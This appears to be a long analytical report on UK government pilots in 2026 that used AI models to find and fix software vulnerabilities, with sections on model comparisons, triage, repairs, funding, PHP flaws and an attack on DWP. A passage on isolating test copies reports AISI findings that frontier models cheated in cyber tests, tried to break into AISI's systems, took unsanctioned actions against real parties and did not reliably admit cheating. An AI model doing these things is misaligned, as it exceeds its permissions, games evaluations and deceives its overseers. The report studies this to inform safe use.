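The differences are clearest in writing exploits, the code or input that turns a flaw into a break-in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Epoch could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Companies with access to Mythos recorded far more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

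The security company Forescout saw a similar split when it tested 50 models in 2026. All of them completed its vulnerability research tasks, but only half could produce a working exploit by themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed to develop an exploit.

The hackathon teams were reading code and did not need to break into anything, so they could probably manage without the model that was best at writing exploits. But a model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thought this partly explained why Mythos produced relatively few false positives.

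Claims that small models can match Mythos at finding flaws also depend on how much help the small models get. The start-up AISLE, which sells an AI security system, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". AISLE showed eight models an isolated piece of code containing a flaw that Mythos had found. According to Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* (2026), all eight flagged the flaw, but only one reliably recognised that the repaired version was safe. A department that used one of the other seven would keep getting reports about a flaw it had already fixed.

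*Needles and haystacks* describes a test by Semgrep, which makes one of the scanners used in the hackathons. When given only the function that contained the flaw, three frontier models found it, and the downloadable model Qwen 3.6 matched the best two in six of eight attempts. When Qwen had to find the right function itself, it succeeded once in eight attempts. DeepSeek failed even when given only the flawed function.

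In both tests, someone who already knew where the flaw was had isolated the relevant code. A department searching its own repositories does not know where to look, but scanners or a first agent can narrow the search. This is one way structure can make up for a weaker model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde avoided this problem by making every model search the same code without being told where the flaws were. They tried 24 combinations of model and harness. The downloadable GLM-5.3 found the most confirmed security flaws, averaging 121 per run at $0.87 each. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 at $0.11 each, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5 at $1.34 each. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged only 11.5. The prices exclude the later review, and different companies' models often ran in different harnesses, so the results don't compare the models alone. They still suggest that a department can save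 a lot of money by trying several models on its own code before choosing one.

Models with similar totals did not find the same flaws. All the combinations together found 265 flaws, of which GLM-5.3 found 160 in two runs. Another 38 came from one model alone. A typical single run missed 9% to 32% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from combining agents. The researchers gave the agents 265 code changes that had each introduced a flaw (the total matches the other one by coincidence). GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a harness built for security work, found 126 of the flaws, or 47.5%. The agents' combined findings covered 242, or 91.3%.

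So GC3 was probably right that no team needed one particular model, but the choice of model still affects which flaws a team finds. Once a department has a good model, running a second one from another company may help more than paying for a slightly better one, though the second model adds its own false positives.

### Why triage takes so much time

GC3 warned that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. AISI's search of its own research platform shows what takes the time. For two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (unsafe settings) in a test copy of the platform that held no real users' data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to steal passwords or reach other people's work.

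They compared three methods:

| Method | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the source code | Little at the start, but the most overall, because experienced engineers had to check the reports | The most reports of high and critical flaws, many of them overstated or impossible to exploit |
| An agent probes the running platform | Engineers first had to build an automated test with a defined goal | A way for the agent to increase its own privileges and reach data it should not see |
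| A researcher directs the model | The researcher approved every action and followed the best leads by hand | The same weakness |

AISI concluded that the methods with more human investment gave "more conclusive and actionable results". A likely reason is that an agent working on a running system can prove a finding by, for example, reaching another user's files, while an agent that only reads code can report anything that looks suspicious. Some reports from code reading concerned deliberate choices by AISI's engineers, which only people who knew the platform could recognise.

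The engineers who built the automated test also had to decide in advance what would count as a success. That took time, but they then didn't have to decide again for every report. The running costs were small. One model found the whole five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the project used less than £1,000. Every model found something worth fixing, but AISI did not publish a ranking.

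A department could go further than the hackathon teams by setting up a copy of its service with invented data and asking an agent to try to prove the most serious findings on it. Galea Curmi and Wilde did something similar in their final review, when they used an isolated copy to confirm that flaws were real.

The copy would have to be well isolated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, by breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI later disclosed another incident, in which agents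 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. A department should therefore check the record of an agent's actions as well as the agent's report. This is less of a worry when an agent can only read files, which is one advantage of the hackathons' approach.

False positives have probably become less common, though the available tests are hard to compare. In a 2025 experiment described by DZone, researchers checked more than 400 findings from two AI agents by hand and found that 14% of one agent's findings and 18% of the other's were real. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that about 30% of findings at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false, and that the rate fell as the company taught the model about the systems it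 was searching. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, 5.5% to 34.5% of security reports were false or unresolved after each model had discarded the findings it no longer classed as real.

That self-check also threw out real flaws. The researchers rechecked 1,232 reports that the models had rejected and judged 680 of them to be true. Many were duplicates of findings that the models had kept. After removing these, the researchers counted 455 real defects lost and 3,979 kept, a loss of about 10% of the real defects.

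A different kind of check may lose fewer real findings. The scanner in *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models can rediscover known flaws, collects three reviews of each finding and passes them to another model, the arbiter, which also sees the code. The arbiter decides from the code instead of counting votes, so two careless reviewers can't automatically outvote a careful one.

Triage may also yield fewer real flaws when a department repeats a search. Suppose the first search of the fishing licence site gives 50 real findings and 50 false ones, and the programmers fix all the real flaws. A second search might find five new flaws and report the same 50 false ones again. The department could avoid most of these repeats by recording why it rejected each finding and giving the record to the next agent.

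The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners before they received Mythos's results. In those results they found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives, according to Epoch. Much of the government's code has had less attention than curl, so the first searches should find more vulnerabilities, but later searches will probably find fewer as departments fix the obvious problems.

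A month before GC3 published its lessons, the NCSC had issued similar advice in *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026). According to Digital Watch, the NCSC wanted organisations to ask first what they were trying to achieve and whether AI was the best way to do it. It thought patching known flaws and controlling access mattered more for most organisations than searching for unknown flaws.

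It supported this by comparing the 40,000 or so CVE entries for 2025 with the 400 or so newly exploited vulnerabilities added to an American government catalogue that year. Only about 40 of those 400 were zero-days when the attacks began. The catalogue covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so the true numbers are higher, but attackers evidently use a small fraction of the flaws that exist. A team that works through its list in order, without checking which flaws an attacker could reach, will waste much of its time.

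The NCSC also advised starting with the systems that outsiders can reach. The hackathons started with public code, which is not always part of such a system. A public repository might hold an old data analysis that no website uses, while the code for an important login page might be private.

Other questions were about the risks of the search itself, such as what an AI company does with the code it receives, which country's laws apply to that code, and what an agent has permission to change. These questions matter mainly for private code.

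### Why repairs take longer

The NCSC warned that using AI to look for vulnerabilities could make an organisation less secure if it had no process for fixing them. Staff who spend a month checking AI reports may put off installing ordinary updates, and a long list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

GC3 wrote that AI showed promise for writing patches, but that departments had to introduce it without overwhelming the people who review the patches. Departments had handled the critical flaws from the hackathons through their usual procedures, but those procedures might not work as well if all the government's code were searched.

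Open-source projects had already run into this problem. Volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports during Project Glasswing, and even a report of a serious flaw could go unanswered for weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the timeline for a set of vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the first one on 19 August 2026 with the help of AI. Within two days they had confirmed that a stranger could use it to run commands on sites built with Drupal or WordPress, two popular publishing systems. They reported the vulnerabilities on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the patches on 21 October, 58 days after the vulnerabilities were reported.

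Demonstrations of how to exploit the vulnerabilities were circulating on the day the patches came out. OpenUK reports that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours by studying what changed. Some companies now develop fixes in private and give them to paying subscribers or approved members first. This protects those groups, but a public body outside them may receive the patch at the same time as attackers.

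A department has more control over flaws in its own code because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else or coordinate with thousands of other users. If the code is public, though, the repair will be too, so it is safest to install the repaired version on the live service before publishing the change.

The Canadian province of Alberta tried to use AI to both find and fix security vulnerabilities. The main account is *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), a case study by Anthropic, which supplied the models. HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI to locate and fix cyber security* repeats that account without independent evidence, though Alberta has published its own technical papers.

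Alberta's technology ministry looks after about 1,280 applications and 3,400 repositories for all 27 provincial ministries. Most of this code had never had a systematic security review. According to Anthropic, around 50 agents assessed 466 million lines of the code in 20 hours, a job the ministry's team thought could otherwise have taken about six and a half years.

Each agent would have had to read about 130 lines a second, so the models probably did not read everything closely. The method also suggests this, because a rules engine first flagged known patterns in each repository, and Claude then reviewed the flagged code and gave the file and line for each finding. The hackathon team that started with scanners used a similar method, and both methods can miss problems in code that the rules do not flag. Anthropic said that the scan nevertheless found problems that traditional tools had missed.

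Claude also wrote many of the repairs. If an old program had no automated tests to check that a change had not broken anything, Claude wrote them before it changed the code. It rebuilt some programs that were too outdated to patch. One was a subsidy programme's website that had taken five months to write about 25 years earlier. Rebuilding a system like this could take as little as four or five days. The ministry's engineers reviewed and approved every patch before release.

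That approval is sensible, but it means the number of engineers still limits how fast the province can make repairs. A rebuilt program may also be hard to review, because the engineers have to check that it still does everything the old one did, including things nobody wrote down, such as an exception for farmers who applied before a certain date.

Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities the agents found, how many of those were false positives or how many the ministry had repaired. The 20 hours cover only the scan, so they can't be compared with the time GC3's departments took to find and fix their flaws. But Alberta had searched every repository it owned, while the British teams had so far searched only code that was already public.

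## June to December 2026: the second pilot and the larger programme

In its June case study, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) promised a second pilot with more departments and additional models. It also planned to extend the search from public code to "closed-source estates", meaning departmental software whose code is private. By October the total from the two pilots had risen to 1,352 vulnerabilities, but the government had published far less about the second pilot than about the first.

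### The October total

In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (HCWS357), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said two pilots had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities. The pilots covered 18 departments and 548 code repositories.

That averages about 2.5 vulnerabilities per repository and 75 per department, though a few neglected repositories could account for most of them. It is also unclear whether the teams searched only 548 repositories or found flaws in 548 of a larger number. If they searched more, the average across all the code they searched would be lower.

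Subtracting the first pilot's 407 findings leaves 945 for the second. But the government may not have counted both pilots in the same way, because GC3 counted findings and Narayan counted vulnerabilities that somebody had addressed. If somebody had addressed only 300 of the first 407, the second pilot would account for 1,052, so 945 is probably a minimum.

On these figures, the second pilot found more than twice as many flaws as the first. The teams were not necessarily better at searching, since they covered more departments and may have had more time. GC3 ran the first pilot for about a month, while the second took place sometime in the four months between the case study and Narayan's statement. The government did not publish the second pilot's length or cost. At the first pilot's rate of £32 per finding, 945 findings would have cost about £30,000 in tokens.

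GC3 may have kept the original nine organisations and added nine more, or recruited mostly new ones. Eighteen is about 4% of the roughly 465 public bodies in central government, though large ministries run many more important systems than small agencies do. Alberta searched about 3,400 repositories, six times as many as the two British pilots.

Narayan gave a different number later in October. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the BBC about 500 previously unknown flaws that AI had uncovered in some public bodies. If these came from the two pilots, about 37% of the 1,352 were new to the departments, a share that GC3 left out of its June account. But Narayan may have been talking about only one pilot or about a different search.

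### Whether the teams searched closed code

Narayan did not specify whether the 548 repositories were public or private. He told Parliament that the pilots had helped organisations "detect advanced cyber threats". This usually involves searching network activity records for signs of an intruder, and departments don't publish those records. Some of the work therefore probably went beyond public material, but that doesn't mean anyone searched private code. A first search of private code would have been an obvious thing to announce, so the fact that he didn't mention one is slight evidence that it didn't happen.

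Private code takes more preparation. Suppose the department behind the fishing licence website wants a model to search the code that flags suspicious claims for the disabled anglers' discount. The department first has to search the code and its change history for passwords and keys, and replace any that still work. It also has to look for personal data, because programmers sometimes test software on copies of real records, and a folder of sample claims might contain anglers' medical details.

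The department then has to check that it may share the code. If a supplier wrote the fraud checks, the contract may forbid the department from passing them to another company. The department also has to check the code's security classification. Most government work is OFFICIAL, the lowest of three levels, but a department could not send SECRET code to an ordinary commercial service.

The department also needs an agreement with the AI company about how long the company keeps the code, where the code is stored, which staff can read it and whether the company may train models on it. If the company's servers hold a copy of the fraud rules, a thief could steal them from there as well as from the department. The department could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but it would need the hardware and staff to do so, and the model would be some months behind the best ones.

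Alberta managed to search all its code, so these obstacles can be overcome. But four months is a short time for 18 departments to clear private code and agree terms. The second pilot may have searched mostly public code, with a few private repositories as a trial.

GC3 does not appear to have published an account of the second pilot's methods. The Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October linked its claim about the two pilots to GC3's June case study, which predates the second pilot. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the teams reused the six-stage pipeline or the Claude Skills, or how many false positives they discarded.

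They also do not know which "additional models" the teams tried. The American ban on foreign use of Mythos and Fable took effect on the day GC3 announced the second pilot. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest frontier models, and that AISI had resumed its tests by October. If the restrictions also kept the best models from the departments, the second pilot was a good test of GC3's lesson that the model matters less than how people use it, and a comparison with the first pilot's results would be worth publishing.

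The closest published example of a search beyond public code is AISI's work on its own research platform. The critical flaws there included unsafe infrastructure settings, ways for a user to gain extra privileges, and weaknesses in the outside software and tools that the platform depended on (its supply chain). Departments that let a model search their private repositories may well find similar problems, since private repositories often hold the configuration of live systems.

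### What officials claimed about repairs

Between June and December, officials described the repairs in four ways:

| Date and speaker | Claim | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, GC3 | Departments had remediated all critical weaknesses and patched the high-risk ones they judged exploitable | First pilot |
| 12 October, Narayan | The pilots had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities | Both pilots |
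| 12 October, Cabinet Office | The pilots had helped to identify and fix "over a thousand potential" vulnerabilities | Both pilots |
| 1 December, DCMS | Departments had dealt with all critical weaknesses | Both pilots |

Narayan's statement that all 1,352 vulnerabilities had been addressed does not necessarily mean that they had all been repaired. A department can address a vulnerability by patching it, blocking access to the faulty page or switching off the service. It might also use the word for a decision that the risk is small enough to accept. His claim carries extra weight because the Ministerial Code requires ministers to correct mistakes in what they tell Parliament.

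The Cabinet Office used a stronger verb, "fix", but weakened the claim with "potential", since a programmer who tidies a suspicious but harmless line of code has arguably fixed a potential vulnerability. "Over a thousand" may be 1,352 rounded down, or it may mean that departments had fixed about a thousand and dealt with the rest in other ways. A day later, Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, dropped "potential" and described more than 1,000 vulnerabilities that the pilots had helped to identify and fix.

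DCMS made the clearest claim, but it covers only critical flaws, and the government has not published how many of those there were. If departments had repaired all 1,352 vulnerabilities, a spokesperson would probably have said so. Some of the less serious flaws were therefore probably still in the code in December, perhaps behind other safeguards or waiting for a routine update.

All these claims could be true together. Suppose, as an invented example, that departments patched 40 critical flaws and 700 less serious ones, put safeguards around another 400 and decided that the remaining 212 were harmless. They would have addressed 1,352 findings, including every critical one, and fixed 1,140 potential vulnerabilities if a safeguard counts as a fix. But an intruder who got past the safeguards could still exploit 400 flaws.

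### The extension and its funding

In the same statement, Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of what he called the frontier AI hardening programme. Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack by repairing its flaws, closing unneeded entry points and limiting what an intruder can reach. The Government Cyber Unit runs the programme. The Cabinet Office intended it to reduce risk in the short term and later to support wider use of AI for defence across the public sector.

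The unit was to keep working with departments on weaknesses in the "highest risk systems". Narayan did not name these systems or explain how the unit would choose them. Likely candidates include the 63 ageing systems that departments had rated red.

Such systems would be a harder test than the hackathons. Their code is rarely public, and in some cases only the supplier may have it. A model could explain an old program to staff who never learned its programming language. But if nobody dares to change the program, the department may have to isolate it from the internet or replace it, and replacing it can cost far more than patching it.

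Narayan's statement did not include a budget. In December, Chapman reported that the government had allocated £24 million to the expansion, but not how it would divide the money or over what period. That sum is about 1,850 times the first pilot's token bill, so the government must expect to pay for much more than another round of hackathons. At £500 a day, £24 million would pay about 220 specialists for a year.

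The government announced a larger sum for AI cyber defence on 24 October, four days before the Budget. According to Stan, this £130 million had two parts:

- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. This includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies.
- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which would use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

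The £24 million for the hardening programme is probably separate, because the two parts add up to the full £130 million and Stan does not mention the programme, and especially because the programme is for the government's own systems. The money could still come out of the £35 million left in the Cyber Shield budget after the fund for companies, so adding the two announcements together could count some of it twice.

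### Who was responsible after the summer

The second pilot took place during the break-up of DSIT, which had run GC3 with the NCSC. In July the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved digital policy to DCMS. At first it was unclear which department would house the Government Digital Service (GDS), according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

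By September the Government Cyber Unit had also moved to DCMS. The department's organisation chart, *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), places it under the director general for digital foundations. GC3 is part of the unit, so it presumably moved too. GDS was in the same department, under two other directors general. The officials who search public code for flaws and those who tell public bodies to keep their code open therefore now have the same permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. If the searches show that publishing code helps attackers more than GDS had assumed, the two groups should find it easier to agree on a response.

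Political responsibility was more divided. Narayan announced the extension in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published jointly with DSIT's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Muncaster quotes him as saying he would lead the work with the security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the cyber minister at DCMS, Liz Lloyd. Three ministers may have more influence over reluctant departments than one, but it is less clear which of them would answer for slow progress. Each department's accounting officer remained personally accountable for the department's repairs.

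Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that had overseen DSIT, warned in August that the departments taking over DSIT's work might be unable to give it enough attention, as Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reports. The pilots seem to have continued, since their total had more than tripled by October. The upheaval may partly explain why GC3 published no second case study, but nobody in government has said so.

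### Project Dromos and the December coverage

The October figures attracted much more attention on 1 December, when The i Paper published its own report on them. Its newsletter promoting the story, *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026), described the flaws as alarming. Reuters also reported the figures that day, and DCMS confirmed the results. The figures were seven weeks old, but an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November had made the government's defences more newsworthy.

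Chapman's article the next day called the two pilots Project Dromos (*dromos* is Greek for a road or racecourse). The name does not appear in GC3's case study or in Narayan's statement to Parliament, so anyone looking for the official account has to search for the hackathons or the hardening programme.

Some of the coverage made the results sound worse than they were. The i Paper's newsletter described the flaws as still "lurking" and did not mention repairs. The Reuters headline, which appears in iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws in government* (2026), described them as flaws in government systems. Narayan had said they were in code repositories, and a flaw in a repository does not always exist in the live service.

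The coverage also described a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. This is probably the GitHub Actions flaw that GC3 described in June, because in both accounts an outsider could run code and the service is unnamed. Journalists could also have found GC3's description through the link in the October press release.

In the June case, however, the outsider's commands would have run on a build machine for a repository that supported the service, not on the service itself. A short summary could easily leave out this distinction. Chapman wrote that the technical details were still secret, which would be wrong if the flaw was the one from June, because GC3 had explained how it worked. If it was a different flaw, the second pilot may have found something more serious, since an intruder on the service itself might have been able to read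 citizens' data straight away.

### Occasional searches and constant attackers

A more basic objection to the pilots is that occasional searches cannot keep up with attackers who search all the time. Programmers change the code after each search, and any change can add a flaw. If a department searches every six months, a new flaw will remain for an average of three months before the next search, and an attacker who checks the public repository every day could find it first.

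Code that nobody changes can become less safe too, because a model may miss a flaw in June that a better model finds in November. At the start of December, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment showed that even the same model can find new flaws on a second attempt.

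Attackers can also use AI with fewer restrictions. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned of this in September and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. An attacker loses very little if their agent accidentally crashes the fishing licence site, but the department needs permission before it uses an agent on the site and has to answer to anglers if something breaks.

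But defenders also have an advantage: they can check a change before it goes live. Suppose a programmer on the licence site changes 200 lines, or about 2,000 tokens. At £5 per million tokens, a model can read the change for a penny. If it also reads 100 times as much of the surrounding code, the check costs about £1. A team that makes 50 changes a week would spend about £2,600 a year on tokens.

Staff time would cost much more. If one change in five produced a finding and each finding took an hour to check, the checks would take ten hours a week and cost more than £30,000 a year at £500 a day. A small team might accept that for a site that holds home addresses, but not for one that publishes fishing season dates. Occasional full searches would still be useful, particularly when a better model comes out.

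The DCMS comments that Chapman quotes do not answer the objection. The spokesperson said that AI could "identify hard-to-find gaps in defences", which is true however often a department searches. Narayan had come closer in his October speech, when he praised the central monitoring service that Knowlton-Hung had described in September. That service runs continually but looks only for weaknesses visible from the internet, so it would probably not detect a new mistake in the code that issues refunds.

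Narayan also called the extension a step towards a "broader UK Government capability" for using AI in cyber defence. A permanent service that checked every change would largely meet the objection. He did not say whether the government planned one, or how often departments would repeat their searches.

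## Autumn 2026: flaws found by others and attacks on government

On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AI had helped departments find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities. Over the next seven weeks, 32 government websites went offline because of flaws in the programming language PHP, a security researcher reported more than 100 serious flaws in the government's public code, and an attack led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to shut down its online services. The researcher's search closely resembled the first pilot. The PHP flaws were in software that those running the pilots had no reason to examine. The government has not explained how the attack on DWP worked.

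### A researcher searches the government's public code

Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models to search code that UK public bodies had published. According to Kobie, the search covered 349 codebases from 33 organisations and found problems in two-thirds of them, including leaked credentials such as Microsoft logins. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws. It also mentions gaps in access control, the kind of mistake that let one angler download another's licence in the invented example. Since about 233 codebases had problems, many of them probably had only minor ones.

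Nesbitt-Smith found serious flaws using models that anyone could pay to use, so an attacker could have done the same, at least by the autumn.

One of the leaks was at the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England. It published code on GitHub without removing a credential for Microsoft Entra ID, the service that controls logins to an organisation's Microsoft accounts. The credential was publicly readable for 18 months.

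ControlPlane wrote that it needed only one request to confirm that the credential still worked. A program that presents a valid credential to Entra ID gets back an access token, which is a temporary key. This one gave access to every site collection in the inspectorate's SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. An access token usually lists its permissions, so a researcher can often tell what it gives access to without opening any documents.

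A leak like this can start when a programmer writes a small tool to copy appeal documents from SharePoint to a public website and, as a shortcut, puts the tool's login credential in the code, meaning to move it later. If the inspectorate then publishes the code, somebody has to cancel the credential, because deleting it from the code is not enough. The case gave little support to either side in the dispute over public code. Publication exposed the credential, but the GDS standard already banned credentials in published code, and making the repository private would not have cancelled this one.

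Gitleaks, the free scanner that one of the hackathon teams used, is designed to find this kind of mistake. If the credential stayed visible until shortly before ControlPlane's report, it had been public since about May 2025, including throughout the first pilot. In that case, the teams either did not search the repository or searched it and missed the credential. Missing it would be more worrying, since free tools often catch such leaks.

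The government has not published a list of the repositories in the pilots, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. If the pilots' 18 departments and ControlPlane's 33 organisations had both been picked at random from the roughly 465 public bodies, about one would be on both lists. The real overlap could be much larger, because anyone searching public code will start with organisations that publish a lot of it.

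GC3 could find out by comparing its list with ControlPlane's. If few of the flaws were in repositories that the pilots had covered, the main problem was coverage, and the government could reduce it by running the same search on more code. If many were, GC3 would need to know whether the agents had missed them, a team had wrongly dismissed them, or programmers had added them since. GC3 has published nothing about the pilots' false negatives, the real flaws that a search fails to report, and ControlPlane's results offer an easy way to check for them.

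### The PHP flaws

Researchers at Wiz had used AI to help find the PHP flaws in August, and the worst of them let a stranger run commands on a website's server. Wiz had reported the flaws to PHP's security team seven weeks before Narayan gave Parliament the pilots' results, and the team had still not released a fix.

PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October. A leak had forced them to rush, and Amazon saw attempted attacks afterwards, according to BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. By the next day the 32 government sites were offline. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, told the House of Lords this was to protect data. The BBC and local councils also hurried to protect their services.

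Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 22 October that there were "no indications" of an intrusion. This was an early judgement, made only a day after the patches.

Closing a website is a crude but effective defence. If the fishing licence site ran on PHP, an attacker could have used the flaw to read every angler's home address, while a day offline would only have delayed some renewals. A well-run team could have installed the patch instead and kept the site open. The 32 sites may have run old versions of PHP that were hard to update, or depended on a supplier to install the patch.

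The pilots would have missed these flaws even if they had covered all 32 sites. A department's repository holds the code its own programmers wrote. PHP, the program that runs this code, has its own developers and repository, and the department installs a finished copy on its server. A model could read every line of the licence site's code and correctly find nothing wrong, and the site would still be open to anyone who knew about the flaw in PHP.

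A scanner such as Trivy checks components against lists of known vulnerabilities. In June no list contained the PHP flaws, because nobody had reported them. A scan after 21 October could have flagged the old version if the department had recorded which version it used. This would have saved a lot of time, since the hard part for a large department is often finding out which of its sites use PHP and who looks after them. GovAssure's reviewers had found weaknesses in basic controls, including asset management.

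The NCSC's advice in May to prioritise patching known flaws over searching for unknown ones suited this case well. In October, updating PHP was more urgent for a department than looking for new flaws in its own code.

The government could also search shared software itself. If PHP had two million lines of code, one reading would cost about £100 at the prices assumed earlier for the first pilot, and 60 readings would cost £6,000. That is less than half the first pilot's token bill, and one repair would protect every PHP user, including government departments, the councils and the BBC. But PHP's developers would still have to check the reports and write the patches, and they took 58 days to deal with the ones from Wiz. More searching could just lengthen their queue, so money for maintainers would probably do more good than another set of findings. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (Open Source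 Security Foundation, 2026) uses the case to argue for sustained investment in shared software, and sets out five steps for policymakers.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, spends more than any other government department. It detected an incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). That Saturday, it confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems.

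By Monday, people who receive universal credit, pensions or personal independence payment (a disability benefit) had gone four days without online access. Nobody could make or update a claim online, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. DWP said it was still paying benefits as normal. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) adds that some claimants reported missed or late payments and that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. With millions of claimants, a few payments probably go wrong in any week, so the attack may not have caused all the missed or late ones.

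DWP switched the systems off itself, although some of the coverage said the attack had knocked them offline. The length of the outage is therefore a poor guide to how far the attackers got, because it also depends on how cautious the department was.

DWP said there was no evidence of customer data loss, though some of the affected systems held personal data. How much this means depends on how well the department could have detected a theft. A similar caveat applies to GC3's statement in June that nobody appeared to have exploited the 407 findings. Investigators had been at work for only four days when Burnham, the prime minister, repeated DWP's statement to MPs. His office had also said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments.

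### How strong the evidence of AI was

*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street was more careful that day and said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. The government did not say what the AI had done, and it did not name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment.

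Speed by itself is weak evidence that an attack involved AI, because an ordinary program can try thousands of passwords a minute. Suppose half of serious attacks on government involve AI, and 90% of those are fast. If 60% of the other attacks are fast too, this attack's speed raises the chance that it involved AI only from 50% to 60%. If only 10% of the others are fast, the chance rises to 90%.

The "nature" of the activity could be much better evidence. An intruder that meets an unfamiliar error message and writes a working response within seconds, on dozens of machines at once, is unlikely to be a person or a simple program. Investigators may have seen something like this and kept it private to avoid helping the attackers. AI involvement is quite plausible based on what officials have said, but the public can't check their account.

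"AI-enabled" could also describe anything from a criminal using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fake email to an agent carrying out the whole break-in. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) lists what the term meant in this case among the things still unknown on 1 December, along with how the attackers got in. The Canadian government made a similar claim about AI on the same day as Burnham, after a breach of its export-permit system.

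People outside the investigation do not know how the attackers got in, so they cannot say whether the pilots could have prevented the attack. DWP may have been one of the 18 departments that took part, but GC3, which was also helping to investigate the attack, has not named them. Even if DWP did take part, the pilots would have helped only if the attackers used a flaw in the code that the teams searched. The attack is therefore not evidence that the pilots failed, and it adds little to the case for extending them.

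In October, Narayan, the AI minister, had warned that attackers were likely to breach the country's cyber defences (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*).

### The prime minister's review

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the attack and "a rapid, cross-government review of all departments' cyber defences". Martin could not see how the investigation would differ from what normally follows an attack on government. The review is more ambitious, but it may be hard to do well at speed. In GovAssure's first year, independent reviewers did not finish reviewing even the 72 systems that departments had assessed. A review covering every department in a few weeks will probably rely on what departments report about themselves, as the government did before GovAssure.

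It could still be useful if it included a few questions with clear answers. A department can quickly find out whether it has installed the October PHP patches, whether staff need more than a password to log in, and how many of its credentials never expire. The department would need far longer to find out whether its own code is free of serious flaws.

### What attackers could do by the end of the year

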